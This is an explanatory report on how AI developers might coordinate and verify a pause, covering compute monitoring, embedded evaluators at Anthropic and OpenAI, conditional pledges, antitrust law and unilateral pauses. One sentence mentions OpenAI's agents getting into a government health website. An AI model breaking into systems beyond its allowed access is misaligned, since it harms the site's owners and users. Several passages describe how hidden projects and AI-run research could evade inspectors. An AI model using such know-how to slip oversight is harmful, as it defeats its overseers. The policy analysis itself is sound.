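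A developer might try to avoid detection by spreading its training over many small sites. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a defence of a proposed American-Chinese deal called Plan A, puts the largest successful such run at about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale. Even that run used AI chips. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers, which nobody could assemble in secret.

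Finding the chips does not reveal how they are being used. The draft treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs of more than 10²². An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, so 16 of them would take about two years to reach the upper limit but only about a week to reach the lower one. The rule on small clusters therefore helps enforce the upper limit much more than the lower one.

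To enforce these limits, inspectors must be able to tell whether chips are training a new model or running an existing one. Scher and colleagues would at first give them continuous physical access to the chips, while engineers develop tamper-resistant on-chip mechanisms to report this. Plan A would eventually also let either country halt the other's chips remotely. These on-chip tools are still proposals. Scher and Thiergart (2024) found in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that many ideal methods were not yet technically feasible, but that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, could often replace them. If so, governments willing to let foreign inspectors in could begin to verify a pause before the technology is ready.

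Algorithmic research is much harder to detect. A better training method gets more capability out of the same chips, and a small team can work on one without building anything visible to satellites. Better algorithms also weaken any limit on the size of training runs. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, a run at the legal limit in two years would achieve as much as a run nine times as large today. Scher and colleagues would outlaw research that advances towards superintelligence or undermines verification, and they point to governments' experience of restricting nuclear and chemical weapons research. They think their scheme would be technically sufficient if it began now, but concede that new methods of AI development could make it less effective. They also regard a halt as the only acceptable policy, which gives them a reason to be optimistic about enforcing one.

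AI systems that do research make checking even harder. Informants are among the best sources on a secret project, and a project run mostly by AI agents has fewer people who could reveal it. The agents may also look harmless to an inspector who counts training runs, since a company can use an existing model to search for better algorithms and put off any large training run until it has found them.

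METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, studied the effect of AI on research at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 and concluded that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. It also concluded that AI research done by AI probably accounted for most of the increase. Mowshowitz observed in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace had hardly changed. The acceleration became clear once METR counted models that Anthropic had not released, so rivals that judged each other by their products would have missed it.

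Outsiders can inspect a company's internal models if the company lets them. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the evaluators access to their most capable internal models at the time. Mowshowitz's *AI #197* reports that OpenAI later published the perplexity of its base models, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and suggested that these figures could help in pacing the frontier. Falling perplexity would reveal progress before a product reached the market. But a company calculates these figures itself and could leave out its best model, so someone independent would have to confirm them.

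### What the test ban left out

Agreements tend to cover what the parties can detect. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It allowed underground tests as long as they spread no radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders.

The three governments had spent years discussing a complete ban, including during their test moratorium of 1958 to 1961. Each could detect atmospheric tests from a distance, partly by collecting the debris. But a small underground explosion looked much like an earthquake on a seismograph, so under a ban that covered underground tests, some tests would have been missed and some earthquakes mistaken for tests. The Americans wanted to settle doubtful cases by inspecting the site. By early 1963 they were asking for seven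 inspections a year, while the Soviet Union, which suspected spying, would accept no more than three. The treaty avoided the dispute by leaving out underground tests, and it contained no inspections.

Fallout dropped sharply, but the superpowers moved their tests underground and kept developing new weapons for decades. A similar AI agreement would limit large training runs but not algorithmic research or internal use, so developers would have good reason to shift their effort to those areas. The comparison isn't exact, because AI research also needs chips, and a cap on computing power would slow it somewhat. Still, if AI systems are now responsible for much of the progress, the activities left out of the agreement could matter most.

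### Evaluators inside the companies

An agreement that covered research and internal use would need people inside the companies. Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable. They would report incidents, check that a company kept its safety commitments, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. He cited bank supervision as a precedent. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic made the same comparison, citing the permanent inspectors that regulators place in the largest banks.

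Bank supervisors, however, have much more power than AI companies' evaluators. They are public officials who can demand records and order changes, while AI companies choose their own evaluators and negotiate what they may see. Even legal powers don't guarantee success. Supervisors found serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank but didn't make it fix them before it collapsed in March 2023.

Anthropic was the first to put Amodei's idea into practice. On 15 October 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR staff received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to a Reuters report in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The team had no access to customer data, legally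 privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's findings but kept the right to make narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public.

Those terms were a clear improvement. Under an earlier arrangement, Anthropic could have vetoed all of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), though it didn't remove anything. Reuters had also reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared trade secrets would leak.

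METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows a limit of this kind of access. The evaluators wrote that they could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. The company's stated purpose was to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". But a conditional pledge has to convince those same developers, and they would have to take METR's word for its conclusions, as the public does now.

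METR's findings may deserve considerable trust. A German translation of the assessment, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, lists what Anthropic showed the evaluators, including how much computing power it used for different kinds of training and its forecasts for future models. Anyone checking a pause would want much the same data. METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

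Other evaluators depend more on the companies they examine. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and would pay it for the work. The two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody with other significant commercial ties to a lab should do this job.

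### OpenAI's version

In September, Altman made a matching promise of "employee-like access". Ten days after Amodei's essay, OpenAI published the principles it wanted assessors to follow, including time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November. The table compares their terms with METR's at Anthropic.

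| Evaluator | What it examines | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Models, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic may redact some kinds of evidence |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | The first phase covers only that run |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert human control, over four months | It cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently |
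| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests, over six weeks | It cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

The assessors openly acknowledge the gap. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the organisation's access as "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant further requests, though Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce will also give its full findings to an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) likewise describes access under "scoped rules", with a right to explain the limits of the work publicly. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's work would be less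 extensive than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports a complaint from Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. It also quotes Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for two investigators of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI had recently fired him, so he may hold a grudge, but he had worked with outside evaluators while at the company. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors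 can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

OpenAI linked the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which companies promised independent assessments of their safety controls (quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the company had plausibly kept that promise, and he welcomed the choice of assessors. But he noted that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger pledge, which the programme's terms do not meet. In December he wrote that evaluators at AI companies in general were doing useful work but lacked the full employee-like access the companies had promised, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect. The shortfall looks smaller at Anthropic,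 where METR has broader access and more freedom to publish.

The companies did not design any of these arrangements to check a pause. Checking a pause requires establishing that a project does not exist. METR can learn a great deal about OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run without learning whether OpenAI has started another. A secret project would produce an internal model, and Transluce may not publish results about those. Apollo is free to say that OpenAI refused to confirm something an employee had said. A rival might read that refusal as a sign of cheating and act on it, but OpenAI might equally be protecting a trade secret.

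Staffing also limits what evaluators can find. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory, and that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. After the Hugging Face attack, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material to review that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones, they admitted that the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

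A check on a pause could be narrower than an audit of everything a company does. The evaluators would need a complete inventory of the company's chips, records of what those chips were doing and the freedom to question any employee about undeclared work. They could then tell rivals whether the company was keeping to the agreement, without describing its methods. They could also resolve false alarms quickly, for example by confirming that a busy data centre was serving customers. But they would have to report often. METR's assessment of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October and came out a week later. A developer that decides every month whether to stay paused can't wait that long. It would do better with a short signed statement each month that the company being checked had trained nothing above the agreed limit.

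## Whether a developer will keep its promise

Evaluators can tell a developer whether its rivals are holding back today, but not whether they will keep holding back. A developer has three reasons to doubt a rival's promise. The rival may never have intended to keep it. The rival may have been sincere but want to withdraw once keeping the promise becomes burdensome. Or the condition may be so vague that nobody can tell when the promise applies.

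### Promises that cost nothing

Game theorists call a statement cheap talk if making it doesn't lower the speaker's payoff and it binds nobody. In the earlier example of two developers, with a gain of 12 from building alone, suppose B merely announces that it will refrain if A does. If A believes this and refrains, B does better by 2 if it builds than if it also refrains. B would therefore make the same announcement whether or not it meant to keep its word, so A learns nothing from it.

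Talk is more useful in the stag hunt, where the gain is 4, because B will want to keep its word if A believes it. But the game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that talk can fail even in such games. If B secretly planned to build, it would still promise to refrain to persuade A to refrain, because B would get −6 if A refrained and −8 if A built.

A promise is evidence of what a developer wants only if a developer that wanted something else would be less likely to make it. A pledge that seems unlikely to take effect is therefore poor evidence. Suppose a company would gain 3 units of benefit from the praise it earned by promising to pause if all its rivals did, and would lose 100 units by pausing. If it sees a 2 per cent chance that all its rivals will agree, the expected loss from the promise is 2 units, so even a company determined to keep building should make it. At a 50 per cent chance,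 the expected loss is 50 units, and a company would make the promise only if it wanted a mutual pause or planned to cheat.

### Wanting to withdraw

Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if the people who made it will no longer want to carry it out when the time comes. In a well-known example that Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave in 1977, a government that wants to keep houses off a flood plain announces that it will never build dams there. But if people build houses anyway, the government will want to protect them, and anyone who foresees this can ignore the announcement.

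A developer that made its promise sincerely can also come to want to break it. It may promise restraint when the gain from building alone is 4, then find a few years later that the gain has risen to 12, which turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

Anthropic's February 2026 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-documented withdrawal of a commitment so far. The company dropped its implied promise to pause if its safeguards were not ready, even if no other developer did. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argued that Anthropic had broken promises people relied on. He quoted Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to back out. Some had said the company was ready to pause if it could not protect its models from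 state-backed hackers.

A critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and quoted the words "we commit to pause the scaling". After the revision, Hubinger said he had meant only that the policy drew clear lines, and had never claimed that Anthropic would not move them. Habryka answered that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. He had earlier set up a prediction market on whether the commitments would ever force Anthropic to pause. By April 2026 the market probability was near zero, although AI capabilities had advanced rapidly.

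One commenter on Karnofsky's post wrote that people had made career decisions because of the promise. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in such claims, but that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who had promised what and who had acted on it. Hubinger's comments and Habryka's account are strong evidence that employees encouraged people to rely on the policy. It is much less clear how many people relied on it and what they lost by doing so.

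Mowshowitz also thought the revision would make later coordination harder, because by accepting that a careful company must keep up with careless ones, Anthropic had given its competitors a reason to avoid burdensome restraint themselves. GovAI similarly worried that eleven other companies that had adopted safety frameworks like Anthropic's might now weaken them. These were predictions, and in September OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators within days. The revision had therefore not ended all imitation, at least where imitation required little sacrifice.

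Karnofsky, who led the revision, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that rigid commitments had been a design flaw, and he rejected the idea that Anthropic had reluctantly given up a good policy. In his view, a binding rule helps if the people who wrote it foresaw the circumstances in which it would apply. If they did not, it can divert safety staff from more important work, tempt people to satisfy the letter of the rule, and turn colleagues against safety measures in general. He credited the old policy with making Anthropic's models more resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). But he thought it might have led the company to put too much of its security effort into preventing theft of the models and too little into duller precautions.

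Karnofsky's main example was the next level of safeguards, which would have required Anthropic to protect its models from state-backed attackers. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance they would need this protection within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to achieve it in that time without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar.

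Karnofsky also doubted that a company pausing alone would persuade others to stop. In May 2025 Anthropic had adopted stronger protections because it could no longer show a low risk that its models would help people make certain weapons. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expected this "grey zone" to last a long time, and thought that a company that paused during it would seem to be raising a false alarm. He accepted that pausing alone might one day be the best way to warn others, but did not want to commit to it in advance.

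Habryka partly agreed. He called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he also thought people should hold the company to account for breaking its word. These views are consistent. If developers face no consequences for withdrawing, all their promises lose credibility, including the sensible ones.

The episode is only indirect evidence about conditional pledges because Anthropic had presented the old promise as one it would keep whatever its rivals did. The policy had an escape clause in case rivals were less careful, but to use it Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own models, and press the US government for regulation. Anthropic rewrote the policy instead of using the clause. GovAI described the change as a move from strong safeguards that Anthropic could relax if rivals did not match them to weaker ones that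 it will strengthen if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic's main public reason for the change was fear of falling behind, which a pledge that also bound its rivals would have removed. This counts in favour of conditional promises. But Karnofsky's complaint about badly chosen requirements would apply just as much if every company had adopted them. He also wrote that he did not see the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem. He allowed that slowing down might make sense if the rest of the industry did the same, but did not find that plausible. A company run on that view would have little interest in negotiating a mutual pause.

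Anthropic could also revise its policy whenever it chose. If a conditional pledge allowed the same freedom, a developer could withdraw just as its rivals were about to meet the condition. A notice period would help, like the three months' notice a party must give before leaving the Partial Test Ban Treaty. Developers who had to give a year's notice could still change their minds, but their rivals would have time to respond.

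### Europe's offer of 30 per cent

At a summit in March 2007, European Union leaders promised to cut greenhouse gas emissions to at least 20 per cent below 1990 levels by 2020, whatever other countries did. In the summit's official conclusions, they offered to make the cut 30 per cent if other developed countries committed themselves to "comparable emission reductions" and the more advanced developing countries contributed "adequately". They defined neither term, which made it hard to tell whether the condition had been met.

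The European Commission tried to fill the gap in January 2009, in a policy paper for that year's climate conference in Copenhagen. It proposed that developed countries together cut emissions by 30 per cent from 1990 levels, dividing the cuts according to income per head, emissions per unit of output, past emissions trends and population growth. Other governments never accepted these criteria as the test.

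After Copenhagen, countries submitted their own targets. The United States offered a cut of about 17 per cent from 2005 levels. That was only 3 or 4 per cent from 1990 levels, far less than Europe's unconditional 20 per cent. But Europe had made much of its cut before 2005, and measured from that year its target came to about 14 per cent, less than the American offer. Whether the Americans were doing as much as the Europeans therefore depended on the starting year, which Europe's offer to other countries had not specified.

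The EU itself judged whether its conditions had been met. In a May 2010 review of the case for a 30 per cent cut, the Commission concluded that they were "clearly not met". It also estimated that the recession had lowered the annual cost of the 20 per cent target in 2020 from €70 billion to €48 billion. In December 2012 the EU repeated its offer in a footnote to the Doha Amendment, which extended the Kyoto Protocol, but accepted a binding target of 20 per cent. It never adopted the higher target. The European Environment Agency later put the EU's emissions in 2020 at about 31 per cent below 1990, partly because of the pandemic. The EU had made roughly the cut it offered, without getting anything in return from other countries.

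A clearer condition might not have changed much. For domestic reasons, the US Senate never passed the climate bill that a bigger American promise would have needed. But the vague condition made it easy for each side to think it had done enough. AI companies' promises contain similarly vague terms, such as OpenAI's "comparable" safeguards and Anthropic's "strong evidence". A numerical limit on training runs, with a date and a named inspector, would make it easier to tell whether a rival had complied.

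### Ways to bind a developer

Reputation is the easiest constraint to create. Karnofsky wrote that the early scaling policies did not have to be ironclad to be useful, because companies would work hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing their own standards. This pressure seems to have worked for jailbreaks, but the prospect of bad press did not stop Anthropic from withdrawing the larger promise.

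Breaking a public promise can also have legal consequences. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated an earlier FTC order on privacy. A company that secretly broke a safety promise might face a similar case, but it would be much harder to accuse a company of deception if it announced a new policy before acting on it, as Anthropic did.

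Developers could instead sign a contract that let each sue the others for breaking it, or leave a deposit with a trustee. In the two-developer example, B would keep its word if it was sure to be caught and would lose a deposit of more than 2. If B gained 30 from building alone, the deposit would have to exceed 20. For a leading AI company, that could mean handing over a large part of its value. A deposit would also discourage insincere promises, because a company that planned to cheat would expect to lose the money. But someone would still have to decide whether a company had broken the terms.

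*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, describes a scheme in which a shared auditor could do this. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it, and the other developers are told so that they can pause work on similar models. The developers investigate the danger, add safeguards and resume work when the models meet agreed safety thresholds. A developer that discovers a dangerous capability then has less reason to fear that its rivals will carry on without it.

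Alaga and Schuett described four versions, which differ mainly in what would make a developer pause. The last column of the table follows Felstead's assessment of the legal risk in the United States.

| Version | Why a developer would pause | What this version adds | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | A shared procedure for tests and warnings | Low |
| Pausing agreement | A promise to the other developers | An obligation that the others can enforce | High |
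| Mutual auditor | A contract with an auditor that all of them use | One judge of whether a model has failed | Lower than for a direct agreement, but still real |
| Legal requirement | A statute | Coverage of developers who would never sign | Largely removed |

The voluntary version does little to stop a company from promising insincerely or changing its mind, since each company still makes its own decision. An agreement gives companies a reason to keep their word, but they may disagree about whether a model has failed a test. The mutual auditor settles that disagreement, although somebody must still decide which of the other companies' models are similar enough to the failed one that work on them must also stop. The auditor also has to get access to the models in time, and the leading company has the most reason to delay a test that could halt its work.

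### Would a mutual pause be legal?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which weighs benefits to competition against harms. But they usually treat agreements to fix prices or limit output as illegal per se, meaning companies cannot defend them by pointing to good effects. A pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop making and selling products.

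Even under the rule of reason, safety may be a poor defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who had no part in any sale. But a company's lawyers would have to consider years of litigation, triple damages and lawsuits from state attorneys general, who need not follow federal policy. He also notes that the firm commitments, notification, verification and penalties that make a pause credible are good evidence of an unlawful agreement.

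Public offers can be risky too. In 2006 the FTC settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts. Its chief executive had used a public call with analysts to signal that the company would end a price war if its only rival cooperated. The rival had not agreed to anything, but the FTC treated the statement as an invitation to collude. "We will pause if our competitors do" has much the same form, which may help explain why no leading developer has made even this fairly undemanding promise.

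Anthropic proposed a limited government waiver that would let developers coordinate on safety, but OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the companies could work together without one, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* reports that Altman also said OpenAI didn't have to wait for an exemption before addressing safety. In those statements, neither man said that the companies could lawfully agree to slow down.

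Critics suspect that an antitrust waiver would protect the leading companies from competition. Hanley and Rao (2026) dismissed the request for an exemption as "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to a small group of commercially aligned companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver", though he competes with those companies and so has an interest too. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging" (quoted in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*).

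Other officials have left more room for cooperation. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, promised a meeting to any frontier developer with a concrete concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, argued that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because antitrust law does not forbid it. Most of the antitrust experts surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but saw value in agency guidance. The Chamber is a business lobby, and it quoted only a few anonymous answers. One respondent warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

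The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration among competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them when AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* was written, though a public consultation had closed in May 2026. One possible model for new guidance is the agencies' 2014 statement on cybersecurity, in which they assured companies that properly designed exchanges of technical information about threats were unlikely to break the law. But Mondaq notes that such a statement would not necessarily settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

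Much of the disagreement over antitrust law is about different kinds of cooperation. Companies can probably share information about dangerous behaviour in their models under current law if they keep commercial plans out of it. An agreement to pause development is far riskier. The Justice Department can state in a business review letter that it does not intend to challenge a proposed arrangement, but private plaintiffs and state governments could still sue. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide for companies by the law firm Holland & Knight, concludes that existing statutory protections for joint research only partly cover such arrangements. If Congress required developers to pause at a given threshold, the antitrust problem would mostly disappear, because developers would be obeying a law rather than agreeing among themselves to pause.

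### The standards body and the White House accord

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an industry standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) summarised a later report by The Information, a technology news site, that gave the body's tentative name and a planned launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The authority would set standards for testing models before release and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration.

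Their model is FINRA, a private organisation that regulates American brokerage firms under the supervision of a government agency. Federal law requires most firms that sell securities to the public to join. FINRA can fine or expel members, and expulsion can put a broker out of business. The reports did not explain what powers the AI authority would have. Unless a law required membership, a developer that disliked a ruling could leave. The authority could be useful even before it had any power to punish, because common tests and definitions would make it easier to tell whether a rival had met a condition.

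The White House accord of 29 September is further along. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, are the companies involved. Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out its four layers of oversight:

- technical controls on each company's models;
- an internal team to check that the controls work;
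- an outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the company's board.

The accord does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, though the companies are to meet regularly to develop standards. Each company can therefore choose an auditor and a test that suit it, which makes it harder for the companies to know whether they are all doing the same thing. These four layers might help a company keep a promise to slow down, but they do not include one.

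In early December the administration met the companies and set some dates, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December 2026, each company was to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls were due by 31 January 2027, and the companies would "aim to" have their board committees meet by then to review compliance. Outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor by a given date, so these commitments are at least more definite than Europe's "comparable" efforts.

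Governments elsewhere have tried both promises and law. Six countries and ten AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, backed a "Paris call" under which the companies would allow some independent testing and shut down systems that went wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Google, Meta, the United States and China had not signed, and that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

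Australia chose legislation after OpenAI's agents got into a government health website. On 10 November it announced plans for mandatory security controls, independent evaluation and incident reporting, with a new regulator and "significant penalties". The rules would apply to every frontier developer that wants to operate in Australia, including those that have made no promises. But as Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) points out, the government has not yet published a draft law, a starting date or the thresholds for which models the law would cover.

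## Pausing first and waiting for others to follow

A developer that doubts its rivals' promises can begin a temporary unilateral pause. It stops at once, invites the others to join, and resumes after a while if they don't. Under a conditional pledge, by contrast, everyone keeps building until the condition is met.

In the two-developer example, A ends up with −8 if both build and −10 if it refrains for good while B builds. Suppose that a pause of a few weeks costs A an extra half a unit in lost ground if B ignores it. A's options are then:

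| What A does | A's result if B joins | A's result if B keeps building |
|---|---|---|
| Promises to stop if B stops | 0 | −8 |
| Pauses for a few weeks, then resumes | 0 | −8.5 |
| Stops for good | 0 | −10 |

A loses least from a promise if B doesn't join, so pausing first is better only if it makes B more likely to join. If B has a 10 per cent chance of joining in response to a promise, A should pause instead if it thinks that would raise the chance above about 15 per cent. Stopping for good would be justified only if it raised the chance above 28 per cent.

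A pause might well make that much difference, because A takes on the risk of going first. If A only makes a promise, B has to stop before A does, and gets −10 if A breaks it. Once A has stopped, B only has to match it.

A's readiness to resume also gives B a reason to join. If A has stopped for good and the gain from building alone is 12, B does better by continuing to build. If A will resume in a few weeks unless B joins, B gets 0 by pausing and something close to −8 by continuing. B therefore has to believe both that A has stopped and that A will start again if B doesn't join. The pause must also be too short for B to finish its system during it.

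A pause is usually better evidence of what a company wants than a promise, because a company that pauses gives something up even if nobody follows. But rivals have to be able to see what it gives up. A company that was waiting for new chips anyway loses little by pausing, so its rivals don't learn much from the pause.

The leading company is best placed to pause first. If it is two months ahead, it can pause for six weeks and still be in front, and its rivals have a reason to pay attention. A pause by a company that is far behind would give the leader no reason to change its plans.

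Antitrust law is less of an obstacle to a company that pauses on its own, because it has made no agreement with its competitors. But if the company publicly invites them to join, regulators might treat that as an invitation to collude, as they might with a conditional pledge.

### The dispute over "Against SURA"

Few campaigners for a pause have asked one company or country to stop regardless of the others. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue by the blog's author, Scott Alexander, quotes three who wanted others to stop too. PauseAI, an activist group, asked for a treaty that China would sign. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of a halt, wanted major powers to declare themselves willing to stop together. David Krueger proposed that company leaders agree to a conditional pause, followed by the United States and China, and then the rest of the world. The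 dialogue's supporter of a pause promises to criticise anyone who does want to stop alone.

Alexander did so in autumn 2026, in a post called "Against SURA". SURA stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". In a passage Mowshowitz quoted in his newsletter, Alexander defined it as the view that companies, employees and countries that take AI risk seriously must stop, whatever they expect others to do, "with no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

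His objection centres on that missing plan. Alexander supports a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but thinks it probably won't happen. Plan C is for a world in which the race continues. Vitalik Buterin (2026) sets out its steps in *Contra Scott on SURA*. The companies most concerned about safety build the largest lead they can. Just before AI becomes extremely dangerous, they agree on a pause among themselves and put all their effort into making one system safe. They release it at the last moment before less careful companies catch up. If the careful companies have already closed or lost their most worried employees, they have no lead to use.

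Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied that Plan C amounts to racing. He prefers to judge a strategy by what would happen if everyone followed it, a principle he credits partly to Alexander's earlier essays. Plan C does badly on that test because every company can regard itself as the careful one that ought to be in front. In a response quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander said that his first choice was still a mutual pause that included governments, and his second a pause among the most safety-minded companies, though he accepted that they might fail to arrange one. Even his fallback therefore depends on rivals trusting each other when the leader would have most to gain by carrying on.

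Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thought Alexander had attacked the weakest version of the idea. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposed that a leading company announce that it had stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments. It would move the staff to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them. If the other companies did not pause in response, it would resume training.

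The company would write its own definition of the pause, which Irving considered much easier than negotiating a common one. It could base the definition on its existing teams and projects, then adjust it over time to fit what other companies and countries were doing. The pause would start sooner this way, but rivals might find it hard to tell what they were supposed to match. A company could also exclude the work it most wanted to continue.

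A LessWrong commenter's figures help show how much the option to resume matters. Replying to *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the commenter imagined a developer that sees an 80 per cent chance of a good outcome if it builds powerful AI quickly, and a 60 per cent chance if anyone else does, so stopping alone looks unwise. Suppose also that a mutual pause would raise the chance to 90 per cent. Stopping for good would be worthwhile only if others had more than a 67 per cent chance of following. But if the developer had only a 5 per cent chance of losing its lead in a short pause, pausing would be worthwhile once others had a 9 per cent chance of following.

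So Irving's version mostly avoids Alexander's objection, as long as the company can resume and stays close to the front. The objection is stronger if the pause goes on too long, or if the best researchers leave for competitors while they have no models to train.

Irving also disputed what he took to be Alexander's view that companies would agree more readily to a conditional pause than to a unilateral one. A conditional pledge lets a company keep building if its rivals do, but it also commits the company to act on ambiguous evidence about what those rivals are doing and how they will respond. Irving thought companies seldom act on such evidence, whereas an order to stop a training run is simple to carry out.

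His own plan has the same difficulty later, because the company must eventually decide whether enough rivals have joined. But while the evidence is unclear, a company that has paused stays paused, whereas one waiting for its rivals keeps building. This favours restraint, but perhaps not for long, because managers who are losing customers may be quick to conclude that nobody is following them.

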